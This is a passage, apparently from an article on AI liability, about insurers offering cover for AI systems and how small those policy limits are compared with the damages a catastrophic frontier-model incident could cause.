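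Other insurers are selling cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that pay when a chatbot or other AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. Its approach comes closest to insurance that could reduce harm, because a customer that fails an audit may pay more or get no cover.

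Such policies are designed mostly for businesses that use AI, and their limits are tiny compared with the damages from a disaster caused by a frontier model. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.3 percent of $100 billion in damages. Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. Compensation above a developer's policy limits has to come from its own capital, so what victims receive depends on how much capital is left when they make their claims.
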